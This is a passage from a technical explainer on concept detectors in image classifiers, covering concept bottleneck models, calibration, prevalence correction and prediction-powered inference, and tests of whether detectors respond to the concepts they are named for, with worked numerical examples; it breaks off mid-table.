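Agreement was best on the birds and worst on Shapes3D, whose pictures look simplest to a person. The models must have encountered colours and shapes many times, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the models failed on Shapes3D because its artificial pictures differ from their training images.

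The table's CLIP row doesn't measure the raw similarities that LaBo and label-free models use. CLIP produces similarities instead of yes-or-no answers, so the researchers trained a classifier on its embeddings for each concept. For the LLaVA row, they prompted a model that answers questions about images, and they named the image's class before asking about the concept. On CUB, the model could therefore answer from learned facts about the species without using the image. If the human labels were the usual majority votes, such an answer would even count as correct.

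Debole and colleagues chose models cheap enough to label whole datasets and thought larger ones might do better. Far more capable models have appeared since, so these figures are not a reliable guide to what machine labelling can achieve now. But they show that the quality of machine labels can vary greatly between datasets, and that researchers need some human labels to check it on their own images.

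### A few hundred human labels

In a follow-up, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, kept the vision-language model's embeddings but took the labels from people. Their method, VH-CBM, assumes that images with similar embeddings tend to share concepts, even if the model's direct answers about those concepts are poor. It spreads the human labels to other images with a Gaussian process, which returns both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The influence of a labelled image falls with distance, following a kernel like the one in concept activation regions:

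k = α² exp(−d² / 2ρ²)

where d is the distance between two embeddings, and training sets the scale α and the range ρ.

In the simplest case, α and ρ are 1, the prediction is 0 before any labels arrive, and one image has the exact value 1. For another image at distance d, the prediction is k and its variance is 1 − k². At a distance of 0.5, the prediction is 0.88 with a variance of 0.22. At a distance of 2, the prediction is 0.14 with a variance of 0.98, so the label has almost no effect. VH-CBM uses this uncertainty for active learning, in which people label the concepts with the most uncertain predictions. A linear label predictor then learns the task from the resulting scores on all the training images.

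The researchers began with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340. That was 0.7% of the training images for Shapes3D, 1.4% for CelebA, 4.8% for a set of skin-lesion images and 7% for CUB. The table compares the accuracy of the concept scores using a version of F1 that averages the values for "present" and "absent". On this measure, a detector that always outputs "absent" scores just under 0.5 for a rare concept.

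| Model and source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | Skin lesions | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, all human labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, 340 images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| LaBo, no human labels | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free, no human labels | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
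| VLG-CBM, no human labels | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

VH-CBM beat all three machine-labelled models on every dataset. Even an ordinary bottleneck trained on the same number of hand-labelled images beat them on every dataset except the birds, though only narrowly on CelebA. On the skin lesions, the machine-labelled models did no better than always answering "absent". The concepts there are seven types of lesion, which are closer to diagnoses than to visible features and may be especially hard for a general model.

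A model could do well on the task even when its concept scores were poor. On CelebA, where the task is to predict a person's gender, the label-free model had a task F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the bottleneck trained on all the human labels. But its concept scores had an AUC of only 0.68, compared with 0.93 for the bottleneck.

Much of VH-CBM's advantage may come from the embeddings it uses. With embeddings from DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, a linear probe trained on the same share of labels did at least as well as VH-CBM on CelebA and the skin lesions. On CUB, VH-CBM with DINOv3 reached 0.89, above the 0.86 of the fully labelled bottleneck. But the bottleneck used a different image network, so this doesn't show that training on 7% of the labels works better than training on all of them.

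The CUB result may also depend on how the dataset is labelled. If all birds of a species share the same labels, labelling one photograph effectively labels every other photograph of that species. With separate labels for each bird, 340 photographs might not be enough.

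## How is the presence or absence of a concept read in one image?

A concept detector gives an image a numerical score. To turn the score into a statement such as "this photograph shows stripes", an analyst needs to know how probable the concept is at that score and how serious a wrong answer would be.

### From activations to a probability

Suppose a photograph produces the activations (2, 0.5, 1) in a layer with three filters. The detector for "striped" has weights of (1.2, −0.8, 0.5) and a constant of −1.5, so the score is

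s = 1.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 − 1.5 = 1.0

The sigmoid turns this into σ(1.0) = 0.73. Researchers commonly interpret such an output as the probability that the concept is present, as *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) does. A concept usually counts as present at 0.5 or above, so the photograph is read as showing stripes. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) uses the same threshold.

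The scores of a support vector machine and the projections in post-hoc bottlenecks aren't probabilities. Even in logistic regression, the penalty on large weights affects how far the outputs spread from 0.5. A common remedy is to fit two numbers, α and β, on held-out labelled images so that σ(αs + β) matches how often the concept occurs at each score s.

### Correcting for a rare concept

Many detectors learn from equal numbers of images with and without the concept, as Net2Vec's presence detectors do. Suppose only 5% of the photographs in actual use contain stripes. The correction follows from Bayes' rule and is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of presence divided by the probability of absence. For a concept C and activations a,

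P(C | a) / P(not C | a) = [P(a | C) / P(a | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

The first bracketed ratio compares how likely striped and unstriped images are to produce these activations. The second is the prior odds of stripes, before anyone examines the image. In balanced training data the prior odds are 1, so the detector's output odds, 0.73/0.27 or about 2.72, estimate the first ratio. In actual use the prior odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The corrected odds are therefore 2.72/19, or about 0.143, and the corrected probability is 0.143/1.143, or about 0.125.

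For any training mix, the formula is

corrected odds = output odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [τ/(1 − τ)]

where π is the concept's prevalence in use and τ its share of the training images. In the example, this amounts to subtracting ln 19, or 2.94, from the score. The detector would have to output 0.95 for the corrected probability to reach 0.5.

The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed, so striped and unstriped images must each produce the same range of activations in use as in training. If the counterexamples in training were random photographs but the detector now examines zoo photographs full of fences and branches, unstriped images may score higher than before. In that case, a score of 1.0 is weaker evidence of stripes, and even the corrected 0.125 is too high.

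Weighting the loss has a similar effect to balancing the data. Koh and colleagues weighted the loss for each bird concept to offset the imbalance between positive and negative labels, which averaged about 1 to 9. If each positive example counts nine times as much, the concept loss is lowest when the output odds are nine times the real odds. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a real probability of 0.1.

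### Checking calibration

A detector is calibrated if the concept is present in about 70% of the images it assigns a probability of 0.7, and likewise for other values. To check this, an analyst runs it on held-out labelled images with a realistic mix of positives and negatives, groups the images by predicted probability, and compares each group's average prediction with the share of its images that contain the concept. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

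Suppose a detector assigns an average probability of 0.05 to 800 images and 0.7 to another 200. The concept is present in 40 of the 800 (5%) and 100 of the 200 (50%). The gaps between average probability and actual frequency are 0 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ECE is small even though the concept is present in only half of the images with an average probability of 0.7.

A useless detector can be perfectly calibrated. If 5% of images contain stripes, assigning every image a probability of 0.05 gives an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the label (0 or 1). It penalises a detector that can't tell striped images from unstriped ones.

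### Choosing what to report

The 0.5 threshold makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let M be the cost of missing a concept and F the cost of a false alarm. At probability p, reporting "absent" has an expected cost of pM, and reporting "present" has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. "Present" is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a bone spur is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. A reading of 0.125 then counts as "present", although the spur is probably not there.

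When a person can check the image at a cost R, "undecided" becomes a useful third report. The table gives the expected costs for M = 10, F = 3 and R = 1.

| Report | Corrected probability (0.125) | Uncorrected probability (0.73) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1.25 | 7.3 |
| Present | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Undecided | 1 | 1 |

With these losses, "absent" has the lowest expected loss when the corrected probability is below 0.1, "present" when it is above 0.67, and "undecided" in between. The striped photograph falls in the "undecided" range, so it should go to a person. The uncorrected probability would have led to a report of "present".

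*Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022) adds this option to a concept bottleneck model. If the model is too uncertain about the concepts, it abstains from predicting them and makes its task prediction without the label predictor.

### Maps of where a concept appears

A whole-image score doesn't show where a concept, such as stripes, appears. Net2Vec's region detectors score every position in the image and mark those that score above 1/2, so a person can compare the marked area with the photograph. But these detectors were trained only on images that contain the concept, so a marked patch isn't evidence that the concept is present until someone has measured how often the detectors mark images without it.

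A mark's position can also mislead, because a feature in a standard network such as ResNet-50 can depend on most or all of the image (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*). A mark over a bird's wing may therefore partly reflect the bird's head or the background.

A more basic problem with maps from single filters is that they can miss a concept entirely. When Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU separately for each image, the best single filter for a concept scored zero on many images that contained it. Often no activation exceeded the required level, so the filter marked nothing. At Network Dissection's 0.5% level, a filter marks on average less than one of the 169 positions (13 × 13) per image in AlexNet's fifth layer.

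The pooled IoU can be high despite these misses. Suppose a filter perfectly marks a 900-pixel dog in one image but misses a 10-pixel dog in each of nine others. The pooled IoU is 900/990, or 0.91, although the filter found a dog in only one of the ten images.

Showing only the images with the strongest responses also hides a filter's misses. If a filter responds to 50 dogs and misses 500, its top 15 images may all show dogs that it marks well. Fong and Vedaldi instead rank the images by IoU and show one from each tenth of the ranking. For "dog" and "airplane", the learned combinations produced informative maps for most of these examples, including the lowest-ranked ones, while the single filters' maps made sense only near the top of the ranking. This selection still leaves out images with an IoU of zero, so researchers should also report the share of complete misses.

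### "Absent" and "not visible"

If a photograph shows no dog, "dog" is absent from it. Absence is more ambiguous when the concept is a property of a part. A low score for "black wings" could mean that the bird's wings are another colour or that the photograph doesn't show them.

CUB's original annotations distinguish these cases. For each attribute, the annotator recorded whether it was present and gave a certainty from 1 ("not observable") to 4 ("definitely"). The processed species-level labels drop this distinction.

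Saralajew and colleagues found that the processed labels agree with the original per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% of the pairs that annotators were most certain about. A detector that exactly reproduced the per-image annotations would therefore be marked wrong on almost one pair in five when scored against the processed labels. Saralajew and colleagues argue that bottleneck models that reach about 95% on the processed labels must be predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Some of the disagreement could instead come from mistakes by the single crowdworker who annotated each image, so 82% isn't a precise limit for a detector that detects only what is visible.

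Hiding the relevant body part barely changed the scores of concept embedding models. A confident reading of "black wings" from such a model may mean that the bird probably belongs to a black-winged species. That inference can be reasonable, but it doesn't establish that black wings are in the image.

One solution is to check whether the wing is visible before reading its colour. CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts and whether each is visible, which provides labels for a separate "wing visible" detector. The colour detector can then be trained on only the photographs that show the wing. If the visibility detector returns 0.1, the report should be "not visible", whatever the colour score.

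### Concepts that exclude one another

Bottleneck models usually apply a separate sigmoid to each concept, so nothing prevents two incompatible concepts from both scoring high. Suppose the scores for black, brown and white wings are 2, 1 and −2. The sigmoids give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.12, which add up to 1.73. If the labels allow exactly one main colour per wing, the probabilities should add up to 1. The softmax function ensures this:

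P(colour i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

It gives 0.72 for black, 0.27 for brown and 0.01 for white. Treating the three separate readings as independent and requiring exactly one to be true gives the same probabilities.

Softmax is appropriate only if the labelling rules make the colours exclusive. If a black-and-white wing can have both labels, separate sigmoids are the better choice. Softmax probabilities also always add up to 1 across the listed colours, even when none of them is visible. Subtracting 6 from each score gives −4, −5 and −8, which leaves the softmax result unchanged but puts every sigmoid probability below 2%. The list of options therefore needs "not visible" and "another colour".

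### How detectors express uncertainty

The simplest measure of uncertainty is how close the predicted probability is to 0.5. Shin and colleagues used this measure to rank concepts for checking, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses it in the same way. But a single probability doesn't distinguish an ambiguous image from an unreliable detector.

Probabilistic concept bottleneck models (ProbCBM) report a probability and a separate uncertainty. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed them for images in which a part is out of view or cropped, or in which a species-level label doesn't match the photograph. For each concept, the network represents the image as a cloud of points, a normal distribution with a predicted centre and spread. Training also places one fixed point for "present" and another for "absent". The probability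 for a point z from the cloud is

σ(a · (distance from z to "absent" − distance from z to "present"))

where training sets the positive number a. If a is 1, a point 3 units from "absent" and 1 unit from "present" gets σ(2) = 0.88. The model averages this over several points to get the concept's probability, and uses the size of the cloud as its uncertainty.

The evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that, on CUB and another dataset of animal photographs, ProbCBM's uncertainty rises when something obscures the relevant part of the image, and that higher uncertainty goes with lower concept accuracy. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) found, in a small random sample of images used to compare ProbCBM with the paper's own method, that ProbCBM often reports low uncertainty for concepts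 that look unclear.

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict a joint normal distribution for all the concepts' scores before the sigmoid, which describes how uncertain each score is and how the scores vary together. A wide spread in a score moves the resulting probability towards 0.5. As a simplified case, if a score is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average probability is (0.50 + 0.98)/2 = 0.74, whereas the sigmoid of the average score is 0.88.

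The joint distribution also lets the model update its readings of other concepts when a person confirms one. Suppose the scores for black and brown wings have averages of 0 and 1, variances of 1 and a correlation of −0.8. If a person confirms that the wings are black and this raises the "black" score to 2, the average for "brown" becomes 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, and the sigmoid of that average falls from 0.73 to 0.35. The model is then less likely to read two mutually exclusive colours as both present, but it still can.

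Vandenhirtz and colleagues also measured calibration. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points on held-out data, for the version that predicts a separate covariance matrix for each image. The ordinary bottleneck passes yes-or-no values to its label predictor.

| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | Artificial tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 2.44 | 4.93 | 22.38 |
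| Concept embeddings | 3.25 | 7.11 | 23.55 |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 1.85 | 2.22 | 15.57 |

The stochastic model was better calibrated than the other two on all three datasets, though still poorly calibrated on the artificial data. The low calibration errors on photographs are limited evidence that the scores match what each image shows, because the CUB labels describe the species and CLIP generated the CIFAR-10 labels. If a model is calibrated on CUB, about 90% of the birds it scores 0.9 for "black wings" belong to a species labelled "black wings", whether or not the wings are visible.

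### Disagreement between detectors

Training the same detector several times can reveal uncertainty that a single detector doesn't show. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five bottleneck models on CUB. In a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, all five detected the black plumage with near certainty. For "grey legs", they returned 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Four of these scores would look confident on their own, but two indicate that the bird has grey legs and two that it doesn't.

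To separate ambiguity from disagreement, the researchers use the entropy H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.69. The five readings average 0.52, so the total uncertainty, H(0.52), is also about 0.69. The entropies of the individual readings average only 0.22. This is the ambiguity within the readings, and the remaining 0.47 is disagreement between the detectors. If all five readings had been 0.52, the total would have been the same, but all of it would have been ambiguity.

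The model misidentified the ani as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Replacing the five "grey legs" readings with their average reduced the uncertainty of the species prediction by 0.18, one of the largest effects of any single concept. Across the test images, predictions with more disagreement were more often wrong (a rank correlation of about −0.46 with correctness). Agreement is weaker evidence, because five detectors trained on the same labels can all learn the same wrong cue.

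### Unfamiliar images

A linear score doesn't measure whether an image resembles the training examples. If an unusual photograph produces activations of (4, 1, 2), double those in the striped example, the score rises to 3.5 and the probability to 0.97, even if the training set contained nothing like it.

Recent work on ordinary classifiers suggests that this is a practical concern. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) starts from the finding that classifiers may be overconfident on inputs outside their training distribution. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) ran ImageNet classifiers on microscope images and on rangoli, South Asian floor designs that aren't an ImageNet class. Activations were less consistent across images of the same kind than they were for photographs of cats, dogs or cars, and the classifiers assigned the images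 to many unrelated labels. Neither paper tests concept detectors, but a detector fitted to a layer of such a classifier receives the same unstable activations.

A direct test is to run the detector on familiar and unfamiliar images and measure how well its uncertainty separates them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) measures this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. A value near 0.5 means the uncertainty separates the two groups no better than chance.

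An image's distance from the training examples can also indicate that a detector's reading may be unreliable. In concept activation regions, for example, the density is close to zero for an image far from every labelled example. An analyst can report "undecided" for such an image even when a linear detector gives the concept a probability of 0.97.

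## How are concept readings combined across a dataset?

Running several detectors over a dataset produces a table of concept scores, with one row per image and one column per concept. Researchers summarise these scores in four main ways.

| Summary | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | What share of the images, or of one class, contains the concept? |
| Co-occurrence | Which concepts tend to appear in the same images? |
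| Ranking | Which images resemble the concept most and least? |
| Accuracy by layer or training stage | Where in the network, and when in training, does the concept become readable? |

The first two describe the dataset, and detection errors distort both. The TCAV score is also a share of a class's images, but it measures a concept's influence on the output, so a class can have a high TCAV score for stripes even if few of its images contain stripes.

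### Why a count of detections is biased

Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs contain stripes, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. It marks 450 of the striped photographs and 475 of the 9,500 unstriped ones. An analyst who counts detections would report a prevalence of 9.25% instead of 5%, and fewer than half of the marked photographs contain stripes.

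A larger dataset doesn't help, because true and false detections grow in proportion. With these error rates, the count is right only when a third of the photographs are striped, since the false detections then equal the misses. The count is too high when fewer are striped and too low when more are.

Comparisons between classes are biased too. If 10% of the photographs in a second class have stripes, the detector marks 13.5% of the class. Stripes are twice as common in the second class as in the first, but the share of photographs marked is only about 1.5 times as high.

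### Correcting the count

The marked share consists of correct detections among images with the concept and false ones among the rest. If TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates and π is the prevalence,

marked share = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × π

Solving for π gives

π = (marked share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, the correct prevalence. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. It corrects the total but doesn't identify which of the 925 detections are false.

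The correction can also be small. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a classifier that detects security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, with a true-positive rate of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The corrected figure was 26.5%, because misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the error rates measured on labelled images also hold for the images being counted. Suppose one class contains no stripes but many fences, and the detector marks 15% of its photographs as striped. Using the overall false-positive rate of 5%, the formula gives (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 12%, when the true figure is zero. Comparing classes therefore requires error rates for each class. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states the same assumption when it applies error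 rates from 164 labelled pairs of items to a set of 65,704 pairs.

Too few labels also make the result unreliable. In the striped example, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate shifts the estimated prevalence by (1 − π) / (TPR − FPR), or about 1.1 points. The same error in the true-positive rate shifts it by only π / (TPR − FPR), or 0.06 points. With 100 labelled photographs of each kind, uncertainty in the error rates alone gives a 95% interval of about 5% ± 4.8 points. Labelling 2,000 unstriped photographs instead of 100 narrows it to about ± 1.1 points. For a rare concept, most labels should therefore go to images without it.

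*Agent Skills in the Wild* calculates its interval from derivatives like these. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* instead draws new error rates at random 10,000 times, resamples the data each time and recomputes the estimate.

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative prevalence when the share of examples marked is lower than the false-positive rate. Analysts often replace a negative result with zero, but that doesn't show that the concept is absent.

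Prevalence estimates are hardest to correct for very rare concepts. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 is striped and the analyst assumes a false-positive rate of 5% when it is really 5.2%. The corrected prevalence is then 0.34%, more than three times the true value. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, avoids this problem by applying the correction only within a preselected group of reports where the condition is far more common. An analyst could similarly count wing colours only among photographs of birds, although this would miss any birds that the first selection excluded.

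The error rates must also be measured in the same unit as the count. A false-positive rate per pixel, for example, can't correct a count of whole images. *Catching One in Five* (2026) identifies such a mismatch in its own correction for an automated judge.

### Combining a few labels with many readings

An alternative is to label a random sample of the dataset itself and measure how far the detector's average is off there. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for many kinds of estimate. For an average, such as prevalence, the formula is

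estimate = average of d over the unlabelled images − average of (d − y) over the labelled images

where d is the detector's output and y is the true label. Suppose the detector marks 9.25% of 9,600 unlabelled photographs. In a labelled sample of 400, it marks 37 photographs, but only 20 are striped. Its average there is too high by 17/400, or 4.25 percentage points, so the estimate is 9.25% − 4.25% = 5%.

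With n labelled and N unlabelled images, the approximate 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(σ²_{d−y}/n + σ²_d/N)

where σ²_{d−y} and σ²_d are the variances of the detector's error and its output. Because N is usually much larger than n, the width depends mainly on the errors in the labelled sample. The same formulas work for graded concepts, such as the average size of a bone spur.

The method requires the labelled images to be a random sample of the same population, and the detector to have been trained on other images. If people label only the clearest photographs, the measured error will be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to handle certain differences between the labelled and unlabelled images. The detector doesn't have to be accurate, and its error rates don't have to match those on another dataset.

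A poor detector can make the interval wider than it would be with the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the detector's output. A weight of 0 ignores the detector, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The table shows calculated 95% margins, in percentage points, for the striped example with 400 labelled and 9,600 unlabelled photographs.

| Method | Detector with 5% false positives | Detector with 1% false positives |
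|---|---|---|
| Labels only | ±2.1 | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 | ±1.3 |
| PPI++ | ±1.7 | ±1.2 |

The first detector is wrong on 5.25% of the photographs, slightly more than the share that contain stripes. Its errors therefore vary more than the labels do, and using it doesn't make the original method more precise. PPI++ gives this detector a weight of about 0.46 and gets a narrower interval. With the better detector, the original method is as precise as a random sample of about 1,140 labels.

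Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method by hiding most of the labels in existing datasets. In one test, they used an image classifier to estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms. To show that the share was above 20%, they needed 189 labels with the classifier's predictions and 449 without them. For deforestation in the Amazon, they needed 21 labels instead of 35. In these tests, treating the predictions as true labels gave an interval that missed the true value. The predictions came from ordinary classifiers, but the calculation is the same for a concept detector.

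When labels are scarce, researchers may have to use the same ones both to train the detector and to measure its errors. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into parts and train several models, each on all but one part. They then measure each model's errors on the part left out of its training. This gave more precise results than reserving some labels only for training.

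### Concepts that occur together

To find out whether two concepts tend to occur together, an analyst compares the number of images containing both with the number expected by chance. Suppose 10,000 photographs include 500 with horses and 2,000 with people. If the two were unrelated, about 100 photographs would contain both. If 300 do, the combination is three times as common as expected by chance.

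Detection errors usually weaken this pattern. If both detectors have the error rates from the striped example and make their mistakes independently, they mark 925 photographs for horses, 2,200 for people and 348 for both. Chance would predict about 204 joint detections, so the combination now seems only 1.7 times as common as expected. In general, with independent errors,

measured excess = (TPR₁ − FPR₁) × (TPR₂ − FPR₂) × true excess

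where the excess is the number of images with both concepts minus the number expected by chance. Here the measured excess is 144.5, and dividing by 0.85² gives the true excess of 200.

However, the errors of two detectors on the same layer may not be independent. If the "horse" detector has a false-positive rate of 10% on photographs of people and 5% elsewhere, it will make people and horses appear linked even when they are not. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, found that three of the six networks they studied represented people and horses in ways that were hard to separate, which they attribute to how often the two appear together. An analyst can check for dependent errors by measuring the "horse" detector's false-positive rate separately on photographs with and without people.

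When a concept often appears with a task label, as dry grass does with zebras, the network may be using the concept as a shortcut, but co-occurrence counts alone don't show whether it is.

### Ranking images

A ranking puts the images that most resemble a concept first. Kim and colleagues rank images by the cosine similarity between their activations a and a CAV v:

similarity = (a · v) / (‖a‖ ‖v‖)

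Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Doubling all the activations doesn't change the similarity, but it can greatly increase a linear detector's score. Ranking by similarity can therefore produce a different order from ranking by score.

Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on photographs labelled "CEO" and used it to rank photographs of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, which are common on business suits. When they ranked photographs of neckties with a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. They did not use any of the ranked photographs to train the CAVs. Kim and colleagues suggest using such rankings to find biases in the concept examples. For instance, the "CEO" CAV may partly represent suits, since pinstripes ranked highest.

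The same method can help find images with unwanted marks or backgrounds. Suppose 200 of 10,000 skin photographs contain a ruler. An analyst trains a "ruler" CAV on a few examples, ranks the rest and looks at the first 200. If 150 of them contain rulers, the analyst has found three quarters of the rulers by checking 2% of the photographs. If most of those 150 are labelled malignant, a network may use the ruler as a shortcut for the diagnosis. An analyst could use a "grass" CAV in the same way to find animals photographed on grass.

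The top of a ranking doesn't show how common a concept is, since some images will come first even if none contain it. The analyst should also check a random sample from the rest of the ranking to estimate how many images containing the concept the search missed.

### Comparing layers and stages of training

Detector accuracy at each layer shows roughly where in the network a concept becomes readable. Researchers can see when it becomes readable by repeating the comparison on copies of the network saved during training. They need to fit a new detector to each copy because training changes the activations, and an old CAV may no longer point towards the concept. With a small test set, a modest difference between two layers or two copies may be due to chance.

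Bau and colleagues made similar comparisons by counting the individual filters that matched a concept, instead of training detectors. In AlexNet, filters for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more filters for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. They also tracked the fifth layer during training on 2.4 million photographs of places. Filters that matched objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or slightly more than one pass through the data. They found no sign that these filters had first matched textures or materials.

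When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to the network, the number of matches fell considerably, even though task accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suggest that batch normalisation lets training rotate the layer's axes more easily. As in their rotation experiment, fewer matching filters needn't mean that the layer encodes fewer concepts.

### What an average hides

A single error rate can average over very different kinds of image. Suppose a "car" detector finds 98% of nearby cars and 18% of distant ones. If 90% of the cars in the test images are nearby, its true-positive rate is 0.90. In a dataset where half the cars are distant, the rate falls to 0.58. If 5% of the images in that dataset contain cars and the false-positive rate is still 0.05, a correction that uses the true-positive rate of 0.90 gives a prevalence of 3.1%.

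Mikriukov and colleagues' local concept embeddings (LoCE) can reveal such subgroups. A Net2Vec detector learns one weight vector from many images, which averages out differences between kinds of car. LoCE instead fits a separate vector v to each image. The value at each position p is σ(v · a_p), where a_p is the vector of filter activations at that position. Training adjusts v so that these values match the concept's pixel mask as closely as possible. The researchers then group similar vectors and look at the images in each group.

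They applied the method to six networks, using photographs from MS COCO and two other datasets. In the two networks trained to locate objects, the vectors for "car" formed groups for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars. In the four image classifiers, they found only the nearby and mid-distance groups. They suggest that the classifiers may have learned less about distant cars because their training images usually showed objects close up.

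The vectors for "car", "truck" and "bus" overlapped. Some of the overlap came from labelling errors that gave the same region two different labels. The "truck" label also covered vans, pickups and articulated lorries, which may be too varied for one concept. Across all concepts, more than 20% of vectors had a nearest neighbour from a different concept.

To measure this mixing, Mikriukov and colleagues label each group with its most common concept and calculate purity, the share of vectors whose concept matches their group's label. On MS COCO, purity rose from 0.25 in an early layer of a vision transformer to 0.45 in the last layer tested. In DETR, a network that locates objects, it was 0.48 in the second encoder block but only 0.22 in the last. Concepts therefore don't always become easier to separate in deeper layers.

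The distances between vectors also help find unusual images. Mikriukov and colleagues add up each vector's distances to all the others for the same concept and inspect the images with the largest totals. These included a capybara whose mask covered only its outline, and a photograph labelled "person" that showed only a hand. Such cases barely affect an average over many images. The researchers didn't test whether the networks made more mistakes on these images.

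LoCE needs a pixel mask for every image, so it can't find subgroups in unlabelled data. Each vector separates a concept from the background of a single image, so the vectors for a cat on a sofa and a cat beside a dog may differ even if the cats look alike. A group can therefore reflect the setting instead of a kind of cat. The number of groups also depends on the researcher's cut-off, which Mikriukov and colleagues chose by hand for "car".

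## Does the detector respond to the concept its label names?

Error rates show how often a detector agrees with its labels, but not whether it responds to the concept or to something that usually appears with the concept.

### How a bird detector passes for a beak detector

Suppose a "beak" detector responds to birds in general, whether or not the beak is visible. A test on 1,000 photographs gives these results.

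| Photographs | Number | Detector reports a beak | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, beak visible | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Bird, beak hidden | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| No bird | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 950 |

The detector is 95% accurate, with a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 9%. Its 50 errors are all false positives, and they are exactly the birds with hidden beaks, a pattern the rates alone don't show. The test set contains no beaks without birds, so it can't show that the detector would miss them.

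Here the detector responds to the object's class. It could equally respond to another concept, such as feathers, or to a background of sky. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, prove a bound on how well other concepts can stand in for the one on the label. Suppose s clues are available from other concepts. Each clue occurs in at least a share β of the images, and where it occurs, it gives the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. Some predictor that uses only these clues then has an error of at most

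α + (1 − β)ˢ

The second term is the probability that an image contains none of the clues, assuming the clues occur independently. With five clues that each occur in half the images and are right 95% of the time, the bound on the error is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. A detector could therefore predict a bird's tail colour with about 92% accuracy without using any pixels from the tail.

### Which parts of an image affect the score

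One way to look for such substitutes is to make a saliency map, which gives each pixel a number for its effect on a score. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made these maps for bottleneck models trained on the CUB birds in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Their main method, Integrated Gradients, changes a baseline image of random noise into the photograph in small steps and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three mapping methods they tried highlighted the leg for "leg colour".

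The saliency maps looked similar for joint and independent models. The detectors in an independent model learn only from concept labels, so training on the species can't fully explain the maps. But CUB's majority-vote labels are the same for every bird of a species, so the whole bird helps predict the wing-pattern label. The evidence consists of maps for a few training photographs, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks.

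In their masking test, Raman and colleagues blacked out the region of an image that shows a concept and measured how much the detector's score changed. They then repeated this with a region that belongs to an unrelated concept. If the detector responds to the right region, its score should change a lot with the first mask and hardly at all with the second. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

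| Model and images | Concept's own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
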